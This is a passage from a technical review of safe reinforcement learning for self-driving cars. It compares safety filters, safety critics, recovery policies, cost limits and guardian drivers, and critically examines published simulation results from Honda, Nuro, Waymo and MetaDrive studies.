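Later simulations give a clearer picture of how much time such a filter costs. Mokhtari and Wagner (2021), in *Safe Deep Q-Network for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection*, adapted the Honda approach to a left turn through a crowd. Each run started with 5 to 30 pedestrians, and five more appeared every ten seconds. A neural network predicted where each pedestrian would be half a second later. If the car would come within half a metre of one, the filter replaced the chosen action with full braking. In some versions, another network first corrected the noisy sensor readings. The table gives the results of 200 test runs per agent at the junction used for training:

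| Driver | Collisions | Timeouts | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's rule-based driver | 62% | 0% | 17.6 s |
| Learning, no filter | 6% | 10% | 24.6 s |
| Learning with filter | 0% | 12% | 30.1 s |
| Filter and corrected readings | 0% | 8% | 28.1 s |

The filter prevented the collisions but made crossings 23 per cent slower. Correcting the sensor readings recovered about a third of the lost time, so part of the delay came from sensor errors rather than the constraint. The results were similar at a junction with a different layout.

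The filter looks only half a second ahead, but if the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 1.25 seconds to stop from the speed limit of 10 metres per second. The filtered agent's slow driving probably contributed to its safety, since it averaged only about 3 metres per second and could stop from that speed in 0.4 seconds. Mokhtari and Wagner also warn that their model of pedestrian movement assumes normally distributed noise, which does not describe a child darting into the street.

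Such a filter can still allow many collisions when other road users are also reacting. In *Differentiable Model Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Mobility at Urban Intersections*, Song and Zhang (2026) simulated a junction with up to 10 cars and 15 delivery robots, all controlled by learning agents. A mask that assumed constant speeds reduced collisions from 18.5 to 7.1 per cent and raised the share of successful crossings from 25.4 to 61.5 per cent. But the average delay rose from 12.5 to 18.2 seconds, and training settled at a lower reward than with the other methods. Song and Zhang suggest that the mask blocked too much exploration, and note that agents often stopped when slowing down would have been enough.

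Song and Zhang's alternative changes the action only slightly. One network predicts what will happen over the next second, and another scores the most dangerous moment. The system then adjusts the action to lower this score. It might reduce an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared to 1.5, where a mask would have made the car stop. Collisions fell to 4.8 per cent, successful crossings rose to 81.6 per cent and the average delay was 14.2 seconds. In this experiment, the hard mask was slower and less safe than the learned correction, which has no guarantee. Much of the benefit came from looking ahead, since collisions rose to 9.2 per cent when the system assessed only the current state.

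### Simulating a merge before allowing it

A car can wait safely behind the line at a junction, but on a motorway ramp its lane runs out. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a filter for this situation in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, with a 70-metre merge zone. Their agent chooses twice a second whether to move left, move right, speed up, slow down or hold its speed.

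The filter tests the agent's choice using **model predictive control** (MPC). An MPC controller uses a model of the car to plan its steering and acceleration a short way ahead, here ten time steps. Normally it carries out the first step of the plan and then plans again. The filter instead has the controller plan how to carry out the choice, without acting on the plan, and checks where the car would be after five steps. It assumes other vehicles keep a constant speed, as the Honda filter does.

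If moving left would put the car in the stretch of road that another vehicle is about to cover, the filter makes the car slow down instead. It does the same if the agent wants to speed up or hold its speed beside a vehicle blocking the target lane. Once the car has merged, if the agent tries to move right unnecessarily, the filter makes the car hold its speed instead. The filter doesn't check whether slowing down is safe.

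Li and colleagues argue that the filter also makes learning more efficient. Frequent violations make it hard for an agent to learn, and a replacement shows it a better action in the same state. The agent stores the replacement in its training data, along with the resulting reward and cost. (In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, storing the corrected action hurt agents that used replacement, so this choice may not suit every task.)

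They support the argument with two theorems. The first shows that replacing an unsafe action lowers the expected accumulated cost. Its proof assumes that the original action has a higher cost than its replacement, which is true only if the filter's prediction is right. The second shows that the multiplier used to enforce the cost limit ends up close to its best value even when policy updates are imperfect. Neither theorem compares the number of training steps needed with and without the filter.

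In the experiments, the agent learned faster and earned more reward with MPC predictions than with a simpler prediction of its own movement. Checking ten steps ahead made learning faster than checking one, but results varied more between training runs. Five steps gave the best final performance.

Li and colleagues trained their agents for 500,000 steps in medium traffic and tested them in 400 episodes at each of three traffic densities. The cost covers collisions, risky positions and unnecessary manoeuvres, and a merge counts as successful if the total stays below 0.5. These are the results in dense traffic:

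| Agent | Collisions | Average cost | Successful merges | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost limit or filter | 1.0% | 0.44 | 94.5% | 11.59 s |
| Cost limit | 0.3% | 0.23 | 97.2% | 12.08 s |
| Cost limit and filter | 1.0% | 0.02 | 98.3% | 12.33 s |
| Full method | 0.3% | 0.02 | 99.0% | 11.87 s |

The full method also updates its value estimates using the rewards from several steps at a time, which recovered the time lost to the filter. The filter reduced the average cost from 0.13 to 0.02 in medium traffic and from 0.04 to 0.02 in light traffic. At every traffic density, the full method was less than 0.3 seconds slower than the unrestricted agent.

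The lower cost does not mean that the filter prevented crashes. The full method had the same collision rates as the agent with only a cost limit. The difference between 0.3 and 1.0 per cent is about three crashes in 400 episodes, which could be chance. The cost also includes driving beside a vehicle that blocks the target lane and moving right after merging, which the filter is designed to stop, so the cost would have fallen even if the filter had no effect on collisions.

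PPO, a standard learning algorithm, used neither a cost limit nor a filter but did about as well in dense traffic. Its average cost was 0.01 and it collided in 0.3 per cent of episodes, though it took 12.36 seconds to merge. In medium traffic, however, it collided in 1.8 per cent of episodes, compared with 0.5 per cent for the full method.

All these tests took place in a simulator, although Li and colleagues present the method as a possible way to train on real roads. Their car model ignores friction and inertia, and they acknowledge that it is unsuitable for precise control in highly dynamic conditions. On a wet ramp, the filter could approve a merge that depends on a movement the car cannot make.

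## A learned risk estimate with a fallback policy: Nuro's choice of trajectories

The Honda filter assumed that other drivers keep a constant speed. A designer can avoid writing down such an assumption by training a neural network to estimate risk from the outcomes of many simulated drives. Nuro, a US company that develops self-driving software, took this approach in CIMRL, a system that combines imitation and reinforcement learning. The system chooses among trajectories that other programs propose (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, *CIMRL*, 2024). If none has a low enough estimated risk, a learned fallback policy takes over.

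### One decision

Imitation learning trains a network to reproduce recorded human driving. The network copes with ordinary traffic, but its small errors gradually take the car into situations missing from the recordings, where its errors grow. Nuro therefore uses an imitation network only to propose trajectories, each a list of future positions and headings. A conventional planner can add more trajectories, and a component trained with reinforcement learning picks one from the full set.

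Two networks score every trajectory. The task critic estimates future reward, such as progress along the route. The risk critic, usually called a **safety critic**, estimates the discounted cost of future failures such as collisions. For example, a car catches up with a slow van, and the networks give these scores (the numbers are invented):

| Trajectory | Task value | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
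| Overtake quickly | 10 | 0.12 |
| Overtake slowly | 8 | 0.08 |
| Follow the van | 6 | 0.03 |
| Stop | 1 | 0.01 |

With a risk threshold of 0.10, the system removes the quick overtake. The task policy then chooses among the other three trajectories and, given these scores, would favour the slow overtake. If a car pulled out ahead and raised all four risks above 0.10, the recovery policy would take over and favour the trajectory with the lowest estimated risk. The recovery policy chooses from the same four trajectories, so it cannot brake harder than the hardest-braking one.

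CIMRL therefore restricts exploration twice. The list of proposals excludes most of what an untrained agent would try, such as swerving at random, and the threshold removes some of the remaining options. Booher and colleagues do not report the threshold they used or how often the recovery policy acted. Their cost measures the severity of a failure and can exceed 1, so a threshold of 0.10 would not necessarily mean a 10 per cent chance of a crash.

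### The method Nuro adapted

The division into two policies comes from robotics. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) argue that a single policy learns poorly when it has to both pursue reward and avoid danger. They train a task policy only to maximise reward and a recovery policy only to minimise estimated risk. When the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk is above the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. This is action replacement, whereas Nuro first masks the risky trajectories and uses the recovery policy only if no trajectories remain.

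The safety critic learns from the relation

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

where c is 1 in a state that violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. This is Geibel and Wysotzki's risk function with a discount factor. The next action comes from the two policies combined, so the estimate allows for the recovery policy stepping in later.

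A new safety critic has no basis for estimating risk, so Thananjeyan and colleagues train it on recorded violations before the agent starts. To record violations for their navigation tasks, they placed the agent at various points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In another task, a simulated robot arm had to pull out one block without toppling the others. The agent did much worse on this task without pretraining the critic, but 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good results.

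When the recovery policy replaces an action, the task policy's training data keep the action originally proposed, paired with the outcome of the recovery policy's action. As at the left turn, the agent may come to treat a dangerous action as harmless. That is acceptable here because the recovery policy will also be present after training, and the task policy learns that proposing a dangerous action does not advance the task. Without this relabelling, the arm rarely completed its task, but with it, the task policy may be dangerous on its own.

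In six simulated tasks, the ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a real surgical robot steering around obstacles, it was three times as high. The agents still violated constraints during training, and Thananjeyan and colleagues leave formal guarantees to future work.

### Lowering the task value near danger

A sharp threshold can make a car indecisive. An estimated risk of 0.099 permits the slow overtake and 0.101 forbids it, so a tiny change in the estimate could make the car pull out and then drop back. Booher and colleagues soften this by dividing the task value by a function that grows with risk, for example

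$$Q_{\text{task}\downarrow}(s,a)=\frac{Q_{\text{task}}(s,a)}{\exp\!\big(\tau\lfloor Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)/\rho\rfloor\big)}$$

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and τ and ρ are constants. With ρ = 0.05 and τ = 0.5, the value of the slow overtake falls from 8 to 4.9, while the value of following the van stays at 6. The car now follows the van, although the risk of the overtake is still below the threshold.

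Rounding down makes the result less sensitive to noise in the risk estimate, though the value still jumps when the risk crosses a multiple of 0.05. The formula works only for positive task values. A value of −4 would become −2.4, which would make a risky trajectory look better.

### Learning from rare crashes

The other important change is to how a crash affects the risk estimates for earlier decisions. Recovery RL updates the estimate for each step from the estimate for the next. After a first crash, only the last step before it gets a high risk estimate. The step before that gets one in the next round of updates, so the estimate for a mistake made 20 decisions before the crash takes about 20 rounds to rise. Because crashes are so rare in driving, this can make learning slow and the estimates biased.

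CIMRL uses an algorithm called Tree Backup, which starts at the end of a recorded episode and works backwards. Without discounting, the target for a step with no crash is

$$G_t=\pi(a_{t+1}|s_{t+1})\,G_{t+1}+\sum_{a\ne a_{t+1}}\pi(a|s_{t+1})\,Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a)$$

The first term is the recorded outcome, weighted by the probability that the current policy would take the same action. The second uses the network's estimates for the actions not taken. If that probability is 0.8 at each step and those estimates are still 0, a crash with a cost of 1 gives the three preceding steps targets of 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51 in a single pass. If the policy has since learned to avoid the recorded actions, the probabilities are small and the crash has little effect on the targets.

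### Results on Waymo's recordings

Booher and colleagues first tested CIMRL in Waymax, a simulator that replays traffic recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo. MTR, a published trajectory predictor, supplied the proposals, and the system made two decisions per second. They compared CIMRL with MTR alone and with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm without a risk threshold.

| Driver | Collision violations | Off-road violations | Average distance from recorded path |
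|---|---|---|---|
| MTR, most probable trajectory | 41.29% | 14.22% | 29.93 m |
| MTR, trajectory drawn at random | 43.28% | 15.39% | 30.78 m |
| SAC | 18.03% | 24.73% | 0.58 m |
| CIMRL | 16.76% | 21.65% | 1.62 m |

By learning to select among MTR's trajectories, CIMRL cut collisions by more than half compared with always taking the most probable one. Unrestricted SAC cut them almost as much, with a collision rate only 1.3 percentage points higher than CIMRL's. Both learning agents left the road more often than MTR did. CIMRL's off-road rate, which Booher and colleagues call competitive, was about 50% higher than MTR's.

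They blame the high violation rates on MTR, which places its goals relative to the car's heading. As small heading errors accumulate, the goals drift off the road, and eventually the list of candidates may contain no good trajectory. A better risk estimate would not help then, because the selector can only choose from that list.

The experiment cannot show how much the risk threshold contributed, because SAC lacked the threshold, the recovery policy, the list of proposals and both changes to the learning method. Booher and colleagues do not report a test that switches off only the threshold and keeps the rest of CIMRL the same. They also do not report how many crashes occurred during training, which took place in simulation.

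### Results on Nuro's own scenes

Nuro trained its own version of the system on hundreds of thousands of real and synthetic scenes and tested it on 30,000 scenes chosen to include difficult ones.

| Driver | Collisions | Stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| CIMRL with imitation trajectories | 82.22 | 54.54 |
| CIMRL with imitation and heuristic trajectories | 87.64 | 16.98 |

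The original table labels these figures as percentages, but they are probably relative to the imitation driver's results, set at 100. Read literally, they would mean that this driver collided and got stuck in every scene, which would make it useless. If the figures are relative, CIMRL reduced collisions by 18 per cent and cases of getting stuck by 45 per cent. The actual rates are unknown, so collisions could have fallen from 10 per cent of scenes to 8.2 per cent, or from 0.1 per cent to 0.082 per cent.

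Adding trajectories from a hand-written planner reduced cases of getting stuck by a further 69 per cent but raised collisions by 7 per cent. A car that keeps moving has more opportunities to collide. Booher and colleagues also note that a longer list of trajectories makes exploration harder, although it includes manoeuvres that the imitation network fails to propose.

The other road users in these scenes follow their recorded paths whatever Nuro's car does. If the car slows down more than the original driver did, the vehicle behind may hit it. Some of the collisions are therefore not the policy's fault. More seriously, Nuro also trained the system with other drivers who don't react, so the safety critic may have learned to rate ordinary caution, such as slowing down in front of another car, as dangerous.

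Booher and colleagues write that this evaluation let them run CIMRL policies confidently on public roads. They don't report the mileage, the number of collisions or how often safety drivers intervened.

### The risk estimate is weakest where experience is thinnest

A safety critic learns from situations that the agent has met. In an unfamiliar one, such as a trailer coming loose ahead, its output is a guess based on similar situations in training. If the true risk of a trajectory is 0.30 and the critic estimates 0.02, the threshold does not exclude the trajectory. CIMRL's recovery policy offers little protection against this kind of error because it takes over only when the estimated risks are high, and it learned to minimise the same estimates. Programmed emergency braking would not be subject to the critic's errors, but it would still need a trigger.

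Choosing from a list makes the problem worse. Suppose that ten trajectories each have a true risk of 0.12, the threshold is 0.10, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02. Each trajectory has a 16 per cent chance of passing by mistake, but the chance that at least one passes is 82 per cent. The recovery policy then does not take over, and the task policy picks a trajectory that should have been excluded. This effect might also explain part of the rise in collisions when Nuro added heuristic trajectories.

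Recovery RL trains its safety critic on every step, whichever policy acted, but the published outline of CIMRL's algorithm trains the critic only on steps where the recovery policy acted. If Nuro's code follows this outline, the critic would never learn from a crash caused by a trajectory it had wrongly accepted. The printed formula for the risk targets has a similar problem, because it ignores later costs whenever the current estimate is below the threshold. The inequality may be a misprint, since the accompanying text describes ignoring costs only after a first failure.

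Even an accurate warning can come too late. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that in most of their tasks, the recovery policy was already active when a violation occurred, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy could not escape it. They suggest calling a human supervisor in such cases. That may work for a slow robot arm, but a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres every second, so a supervisor may not have time to respond.

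### How often a safety critic misses a crash

In *How to Learn from Risk*, Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues (2022) measured such errors for SafeDQN, a driving agent with separate networks for reward and risk. The agent chooses actions by weighing one estimate against the other, and it rules out no action completely. The weight on risk rises when crashes exceed a limit and falls when they stay below it.

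The researchers took the stored training actions that had led immediately to a crash and counted how many the risk network rated as high-risk. This share, called recall, ranged from 81 per cent where a highway splits to 96 per cent at a left turn. A filter with 81 per cent recall would let through 19 of every 100 such actions. The figures come from the agent's own stored experience, so recall could be lower in unfamiliar traffic.

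Precision, the share of high-risk ratings followed immediately by a crash, was at least 88 per cent in five of the six scenarios. On an ordinary stretch of highway it was only 21 per cent, though some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct warnings of a crash several steps later. At a right turn, precision was low early in training, when the agent also crashed most often. A filter using the network at that stage would have blocked many harmless actions when the agent most needed to explore.

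SafeDQN had no crashes in tests of five scenarios, but crashed in 18 per cent of runs on the open highway. PPO, which had only a crash penalty in its reward, crashed in 2 to 20 per cent of runs, depending on the scenario. The zero crash rates make SafeDQN look safer than a typical policy from its training, because Schmidt and colleagues first discarded all but the safest policies from each training run and then picked the one with the highest return. Safety also reduced the return in some scenarios. SafeDQN earned an average of 44 at the roundabout, compared with 118 for PPO, and 5 at the highway merge, compared with 45. It earned more than PPO at both the left and the right turn.

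### Correcting an action at a junction

*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Leng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a safety critic to adjust steering and acceleration directly. The agent has two critics and uses the higher of their estimates to avoid underestimating risk. If the estimate exceeds 0.05, the program changes the action in small steps towards lower risk. It stops after 50 steps, and the car then carries out the action even if the estimate is still above 0.05. Nuro's system would instead switch to its recovery policy.

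The critics also learn from near misses, which eases the shortage of crash data that Nuro tackled with multi-step targets. At every step, the method uses a simple prediction to extend each vehicle's movement and adds a cost if the enlarged outlines of two vehicles would overlap. The prediction assumes that other vehicles keep a constant speed, so the training signal relies on the same assumption as the Honda filter.

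Leng and colleagues tested the agent in 500 simulated episodes each of turning left, turning right and driving straight across. They also tested versions with only some of its parts:

| Agent | Average collision rate |
|---|---|
| SAC | 15.2% |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier to limit cost | 12.6% |
| Safety critics only | 7.6% |
| Attention network only | 4.3% |
| Both | 1.6% |

The attention network helps the agent identify which surrounding vehicles matter. On its own, it prevented more collisions than the safety critics did. At the left turn, the collision rate was 4.8 per cent with the attention network and 13.2 per cent with the safety critics. An improvement in a "risk-aware" agent can therefore come largely from better perception of traffic. CIMRL lacks this kind of comparison.

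### Adding a penalty for the unknown

An agent can also treat its own uncertainty as a form of risk. In *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a group of networks predicts the next state and its cost. Together they form a world model, which lets the agent try out actions in imagined traffic. The networks start from different random values and tend to disagree about unfamiliar situations. The estimated risk is

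$$f(s,a)=0.9\,\hat c(s,a)+0.1\,\hat\sigma(s,a)$$

where ĉ is the predicted cost and σ̂ the uncertainty, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The uncertainty includes the networks' disagreement and the randomness they predict in the traffic itself.

The uncertainty term in the risk formula addresses the weakness of safety critics, but these weights make its direct effect small. An action with no predicted cost and the greatest possible uncertainty has a risk of 0.1, so uncertainty alone can never push an action over the limit of 0.5. Elsewhere in the system, uncertainty shortens the predictions and widens the safety margins around other vehicles. Hu and colleagues did not test the agent without the uncertainty term, so the term's contribution is unknown.

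On their longest simulated route, which includes junctions, a roundabout and a highway, the agent collided in 5 per cent of test episodes, compared with 17 per cent for SAC with a Lagrange multiplier and 24 per cent for plain SAC. In the paper's text, the agent's rate is below 1 per cent, which contradicts the paper's table. During 2,000 training episodes the agent had 284 collisions, about half of plain SAC's 556. Its final collision rate in training was 6 per cent, and this rose by about 5 percentage points when the researchers removed the part that predicts how drivers respond to one another.

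When the trained agent proposes an action with a high estimated risk, the system adds random noise to it. This may produce a better action, but it isn't guaranteed to. Hu and colleagues tested the agent only in simulation.

### Separate checks on the road

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design that resembles the filters in earlier sections. Waymo trains its driving model by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where a second model grades the driving. On the car, a separate validation layer verifies the driving model's trajectories. The driving model also produces an explicit list of objects and road features, which gives the layer something more definite to check than a neural network's internal numbers.

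Exploration thus takes place in simulation, and the check protects people on the road. This matches the results for the Munich group's lane-changer, which reached as many goals when the researchers added the safety layer only after training. Waymo does not say whether its layer applies a worst-case check or a risk threshold, or how often it rejects a trajectory. The company reports more than 100 million fully autonomous miles and less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. These results are far stronger evidence than any simulation in this field, but they concern the whole system, so they do not show how much the validation layer contributes.

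Nuro does not appear to rely on a single learned planner either. RoboticsTomorrow's *Nuro Expands Autonomous Technology Leadership with a New Business Model* (2024) mentions redundant systems and a "parallel autonomy stack", without explaining how they interact with CIMRL. On its website, Nuro claims more than 1.7 million autonomous miles with no at-fault incidents. If the risk per mile had been constant, we could be 95 per cent confident that such incidents occur less than about once in 570,000 miles. But Nuro accumulated those miles over years, and it does not say how many were driven with CIMRL.

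## Limits on average cost and a guardian driver: the MetaDrive simulator

Nuro's safety critic scores each trajectory before the car drives it. A cost limit takes effect after the agent has driven for a while, when the training program adds up the harm and makes the next version of the policy more or less cautious. Another approach adds a second driver who can take the wheel at any moment. Researchers have tried both cost limits and second drivers in MetaDrive, an open-source simulator that builds an unlimited number of roads from blocks such as curves, ramps and roundabouts.

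### A penalty that follows the cost

**Lagrangian methods** turn a CMDP into an ordinary learning problem by subtracting the cost in excess of the limit d from the return, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier λ:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R-\lambda\,(C-d)\big]$$

Here R is the return of an episode and C its cost. The agent changes its policy to raise this quantity. After each batch of driving, the program updates the multiplier:

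$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha(\bar C-d)\big)$$

where C̄ is the average cost in the batch and α is a step size. The penalty rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

Suppose the limit is one crash per episode, α is 0.5 and λ starts at 0. Suppose also that one overtaking manoeuvre earns 0.2 points and has an 8 per cent chance of causing a crash.

| Batch | Crashes per episode | New λ | Net value of overtaking |
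|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.2 − 0.24 = −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 0.2 − 0.216 = −0.016 |

After the second batch, the expected penalty for overtaking outweighs the reward. If the next batch again has 0.4 crashes per episode, λ falls to 2.4 and the reward outweighs the penalty once more, so the number of crashes may rise again. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, attribute such swings to the multiplier responding only to the accumulated excess. They use a PID controller, which also responds to the current excess and its rate of change. In one of their experiments, the agent reached its destination in 85 per cent of test drives with this controller and 67 per cent without it.

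An adjustable penalty can also adapt to traffic that a fixed penalty was not tuned for. In simulated merging, a reward designed for one mix of cooperative and uncooperative drivers may no longer produce the best behaviour when the mix changes. With a cost limit, the designer can keep the same simple reward and cost, and the multiplier adjusts to the new mix.

### Checking the cost of each update

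**Constrained policy optimisation** (CPO), a method by Achiam and colleagues, builds the limit into every change of the policy. Wen, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the problem that the program solves at each update:

$$\max_{\theta}\ g^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k)\le0,\quad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^{\top}H(\theta-\theta_k)\le\delta$$

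The current policy network has parameters θ_k, and the program looks for better parameters θ. The vectors g and b are the slopes of the estimated return and cost, and c is the amount by which the current cost exceeds the limit. The last condition, the trust region, keeps the new policy close to the old one, because the estimates come from the old policy's driving and become unreliable for policies that differ too much from it.

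If the limit is 1 and the current policy has a cost of 0.8, an update may raise the estimated cost by at most 0.2. If the current policy has a cost of 1.5, the update must lower it by at least 0.5. When the trust region allows a reduction of only 0.3, no update can satisfy both the cost limit and the trust region. CPO then ignores the reward and lowers the cost as far as the trust region permits.

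This recovery step can slow learning, because a high cost may only mean that the car happened to be in a dangerous position. Wen and colleagues therefore run several cars in parallel. Their algorithm updates the policy using only the cars whose data allow a normal update, and takes a recovery step only if there are no such cars.

In the first test, four cars learned to stay in a lane 3 metres wide at a constant 50 km/h. No car left the lane in any of five training runs, whereas cars trained with PPO left it several times. The parallel version learned about 35 per cent faster than ordinary CPO.

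In the second test, a single policy controlled three cars crossing a junction on fixed paths. Each collision added 50 to the cost, and the limit on average cost was 5. Without discounting, a policy could therefore meet the limit even if one crossing in ten ended in a collision. Under both versions of CPO, the cost fell steadily and then stayed near the limit, while PPO's cost ended at about 30. The parallel version earned a higher return than ordinary CPO and settled after about 800 rounds of training, compared with 1,400.

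### What the MetaDrive benchmark found

Neither a multiplier nor CPO can prevent a particular crash early in training, because both limit only the average cost and estimate it from crashes that have already happened. In the *MetaDrive* benchmark by Li, Peng and colleagues (2021), the SAC agents drove 10,000 steps before learning began. The cost limit had no influence during those steps, which amount to about half an hour of driving at Peng and colleagues' conversion of 200,000 steps to 11 hours.

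The benchmark scatters traffic cones and broken-down vehicles over roads with moving traffic. The agent controls steering, acceleration and braking, and receives 240 distance readings with a range of 50 metres. Each crash adds 1 to the cost, and the car then drives on. Li and colleagues trained most agents for 500,000 steps and tested them on unseen roads. The constrained agents had a cost limit of 1. "Fixed penalty" means that the program subtracted the cost from the reward.

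| Method | Reward | Cost per episode | Reached destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, fixed penalty | 327 | 3.38 | 80% |
| PPO, fixed penalty | 197 | 3.33 | 21% |
| SAC, multiplier | 324 | 1.90 | 71% |
| PPO, multiplier | 270 | 1.82 | 48% |
| CPO | 194 | 1.71 | 21% |
| Imitation of human driving | 102 | 1.00 | 1% |
| Offline learning (CQL) | 156 | 6.82 | 11% |

All three constrained methods exceeded the cost limit in these tests. With SAC, the multiplier cut the cost by 44 per cent and barely changed the reward, but the car reached its destination less often. With PPO, the multiplier lowered the cost, raised the reward and helped the car reach its destination more often, so the constraint did not always reduce performance.

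The last two agents caused no crashes in training because they learned from 36,000 recorded steps of human driving and never drove themselves. Their results show that safety in training is of little use on its own. The imitating agent had the lowest cost in the table but hardly ever reached its destination.

During training, the SAC agent with a fixed penalty crashed most when it was learning fastest. The agent with a multiplier improved without a peak in crashes.

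Li and colleagues also varied the number of training roads. PPO agents trained on only a few roads had a low cost in training but a high cost on new roads, with either kind of penalty. Training on more varied roads narrowed the gap. A cost limit applies only to the roads where the cost is measured, so an agent can meet it by learning where the obstacles on those roads are. A low crash count in training is therefore weak evidence of safe driving unless the training roads were varied.

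### A limit on the next few states

An average over a whole episode also says little about whether the car is in danger now. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, added a second constraint on the near future. Rules about speed, heading and time to collision divide states into feasible and infeasible ones. A validation network then judges whether the next five steps will all be feasible. Its output B should be zero or less if they will and positive if they won't. The agent maximises

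$$J(\pi)-\lambda_l\,(C-b)-\lambda_s\,B$$

where J is the expected return, C the expected cost over the whole drive and b its limit. Each constraint has its own multiplier, which rises when the car violates it. If the time steps are as long as in Peng and colleagues' experiments, the short-term constraint looks about one second ahead.

The validation network doesn't block any action, although Hu and colleagues describe the method as keeping exploration within the safe space. If the policy steers towards a cone, the car hits it, and the penalty makes the policy less likely to do so next time. The short-term constraint is still a penalty, but it gives an earlier and more specific signal than the episode's total cost.

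They trained the agent on 20 MetaDrive roads and tested it on 20 others:

| Method | Reached destination | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 71% | 15.25 |
| PPO, cost limit only | 63% | 2.56 |
| TRPO (related to PPO), cost limit only | 27% | 1.57 |
| Recovery RL | 78% | 14.18 |
| Exact penalty optimisation | 73% | 4.29 |
| Long and short-term constraints | 91% | 1.31 |

The new agent is a version of PPO, so the most informative comparison is with PPO that has only a cost limit. Adding the short-term constraint halved the cost and raised the share of completed drives by 28 percentage points. The new agent and TRPO differ little in cost compared with the variation between test groups, but TRPO usually failed to reach the destination.

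Recovery RL, the method that Nuro adapted, did almost as badly on cost as unconstrained PPO. Hu and colleagues attribute this to its recovery policy, which takes over only in hazardous states, where learning is hardest.

In separate tests of 50 drives each, their own agent completed every drive on a motorway ramp, a sharp left turn and an intersection, and 94 per cent at a roundabout. Its cost was higher than that of exact penalty optimisation at the roundabout (0.88 against 0.60) and at the intersection (0.64 against 0.46). Other vehicles ran into the car while it waited to give way. Exact penalty optimisation had fewer of these collisions but completed only 72 and 86 per cent of the drives, often because the car left its lane to avoid traffic.

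### A guardian in the passenger seat

Peng and colleagues' method, Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO), works like a driving lesson. A guardian watches the agent and takes over when it is about to do something the guardian would not do. In the main experiments, the guardian is a trained policy. For the agent's intended action a in state s, this expert policy 𝓔 gives a probability density 𝓔(a|s), which is high for actions the expert would often choose. The car carries out

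$$\hat a=\begin{cases}a & \text{if } \mathcal{E}(a|s)\ge\eta\\ a^{\mathcal E}\sim\mathcal{E}(\cdot|s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the threshold η is 0.05 and a lorry is braking ahead. If the agent chooses to brake slightly later than the expert would, the density might be 0.4, and the agent keeps control. If it chooses to accelerate, the density might be 0.001, and the expert brakes instead.

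The test measures disagreement rather than danger, so the guardian can also override a harmless but unusual action. Peng and colleagues tried a more direct rule, in which the guardian took over whenever the car came too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road. The resulting agent reached its destination in 57 per cent of tests, compared with 85 per cent under the original rule. The researchers suggest that hand-written rules miss too many kinds of danger.

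The agent stores and learns from every step, including those the guardian drove. In states where the guardian took over, an extra term in the training objective lowers the estimated value of the agent's actions and raises that of the guardian's. Without this term, learning was less stable and the success rate fell to 80 per cent.

Peng and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the expected discounted number of failures in training:

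$$\hat V\le\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\Big(1+\frac1\eta+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}K_\eta\Big)$$

Here ε is the highest probability, in any state, that the expert's next action is unsafe, and K_η is the size of the largest set of actions the guardian accepts. With ε = 0.0001, γ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and K_η = 1, the bound is 1.2 failures, which doesn't rule out a crash in every episode. The bound also assumes that the expert is equally reliable in dangerous positions that it would never have reached by itself. According to the formula, a better guardian should make training safer, and training costs did rise when the researchers used experts that completed only 60 or 30 per cent of their own drives. A fail-safe controller backed by a proof, like the Munich group's, gives a stronger assurance, though only for the manoeuvres it can perform.

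### Crashes with and without the guardian

Peng and colleagues trained each agent for about 200,000 steps on 100 MetaDrive roads, then tested it without the guardian on 50 others.

| Agent | Reached destination | Cost per test episode |
|---|---|---|
| The guardian driving alone | 86% | 1.26 |
| SAC, fixed penalty | 68% | 8.68 |
| SAC, multiplier | 65% | 2.21 |
| PPO, multiplier | 43% | 1.03 |
| CPO | 21% | 1.71 |
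| EGPO | 85% | 0.56 |

The EGPO agent drove as well as its guardian and crashed less than half as often. During training, its cost per episode was close to zero. (The CPO figures match those in the MetaDrive benchmark exactly, so they probably come from the same runs and do not confirm them.)

EGPO's total of training crashes leaves out crashes from the guardian's own training, so comparisons with other methods have to allow for them. Peng and colleagues trained the guardian in the simulator using PPO with a multiplier, very large batches and extra penalties for dangerous actions. The omission hardly matters in simulation, but if a guardian had to learn on real roads, the crashes would just happen earlier, during its training.

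A human guardian avoids this problem. In a smaller trial on one road, a person supervised the agent with a steering wheel and took over by pressing a paddle:

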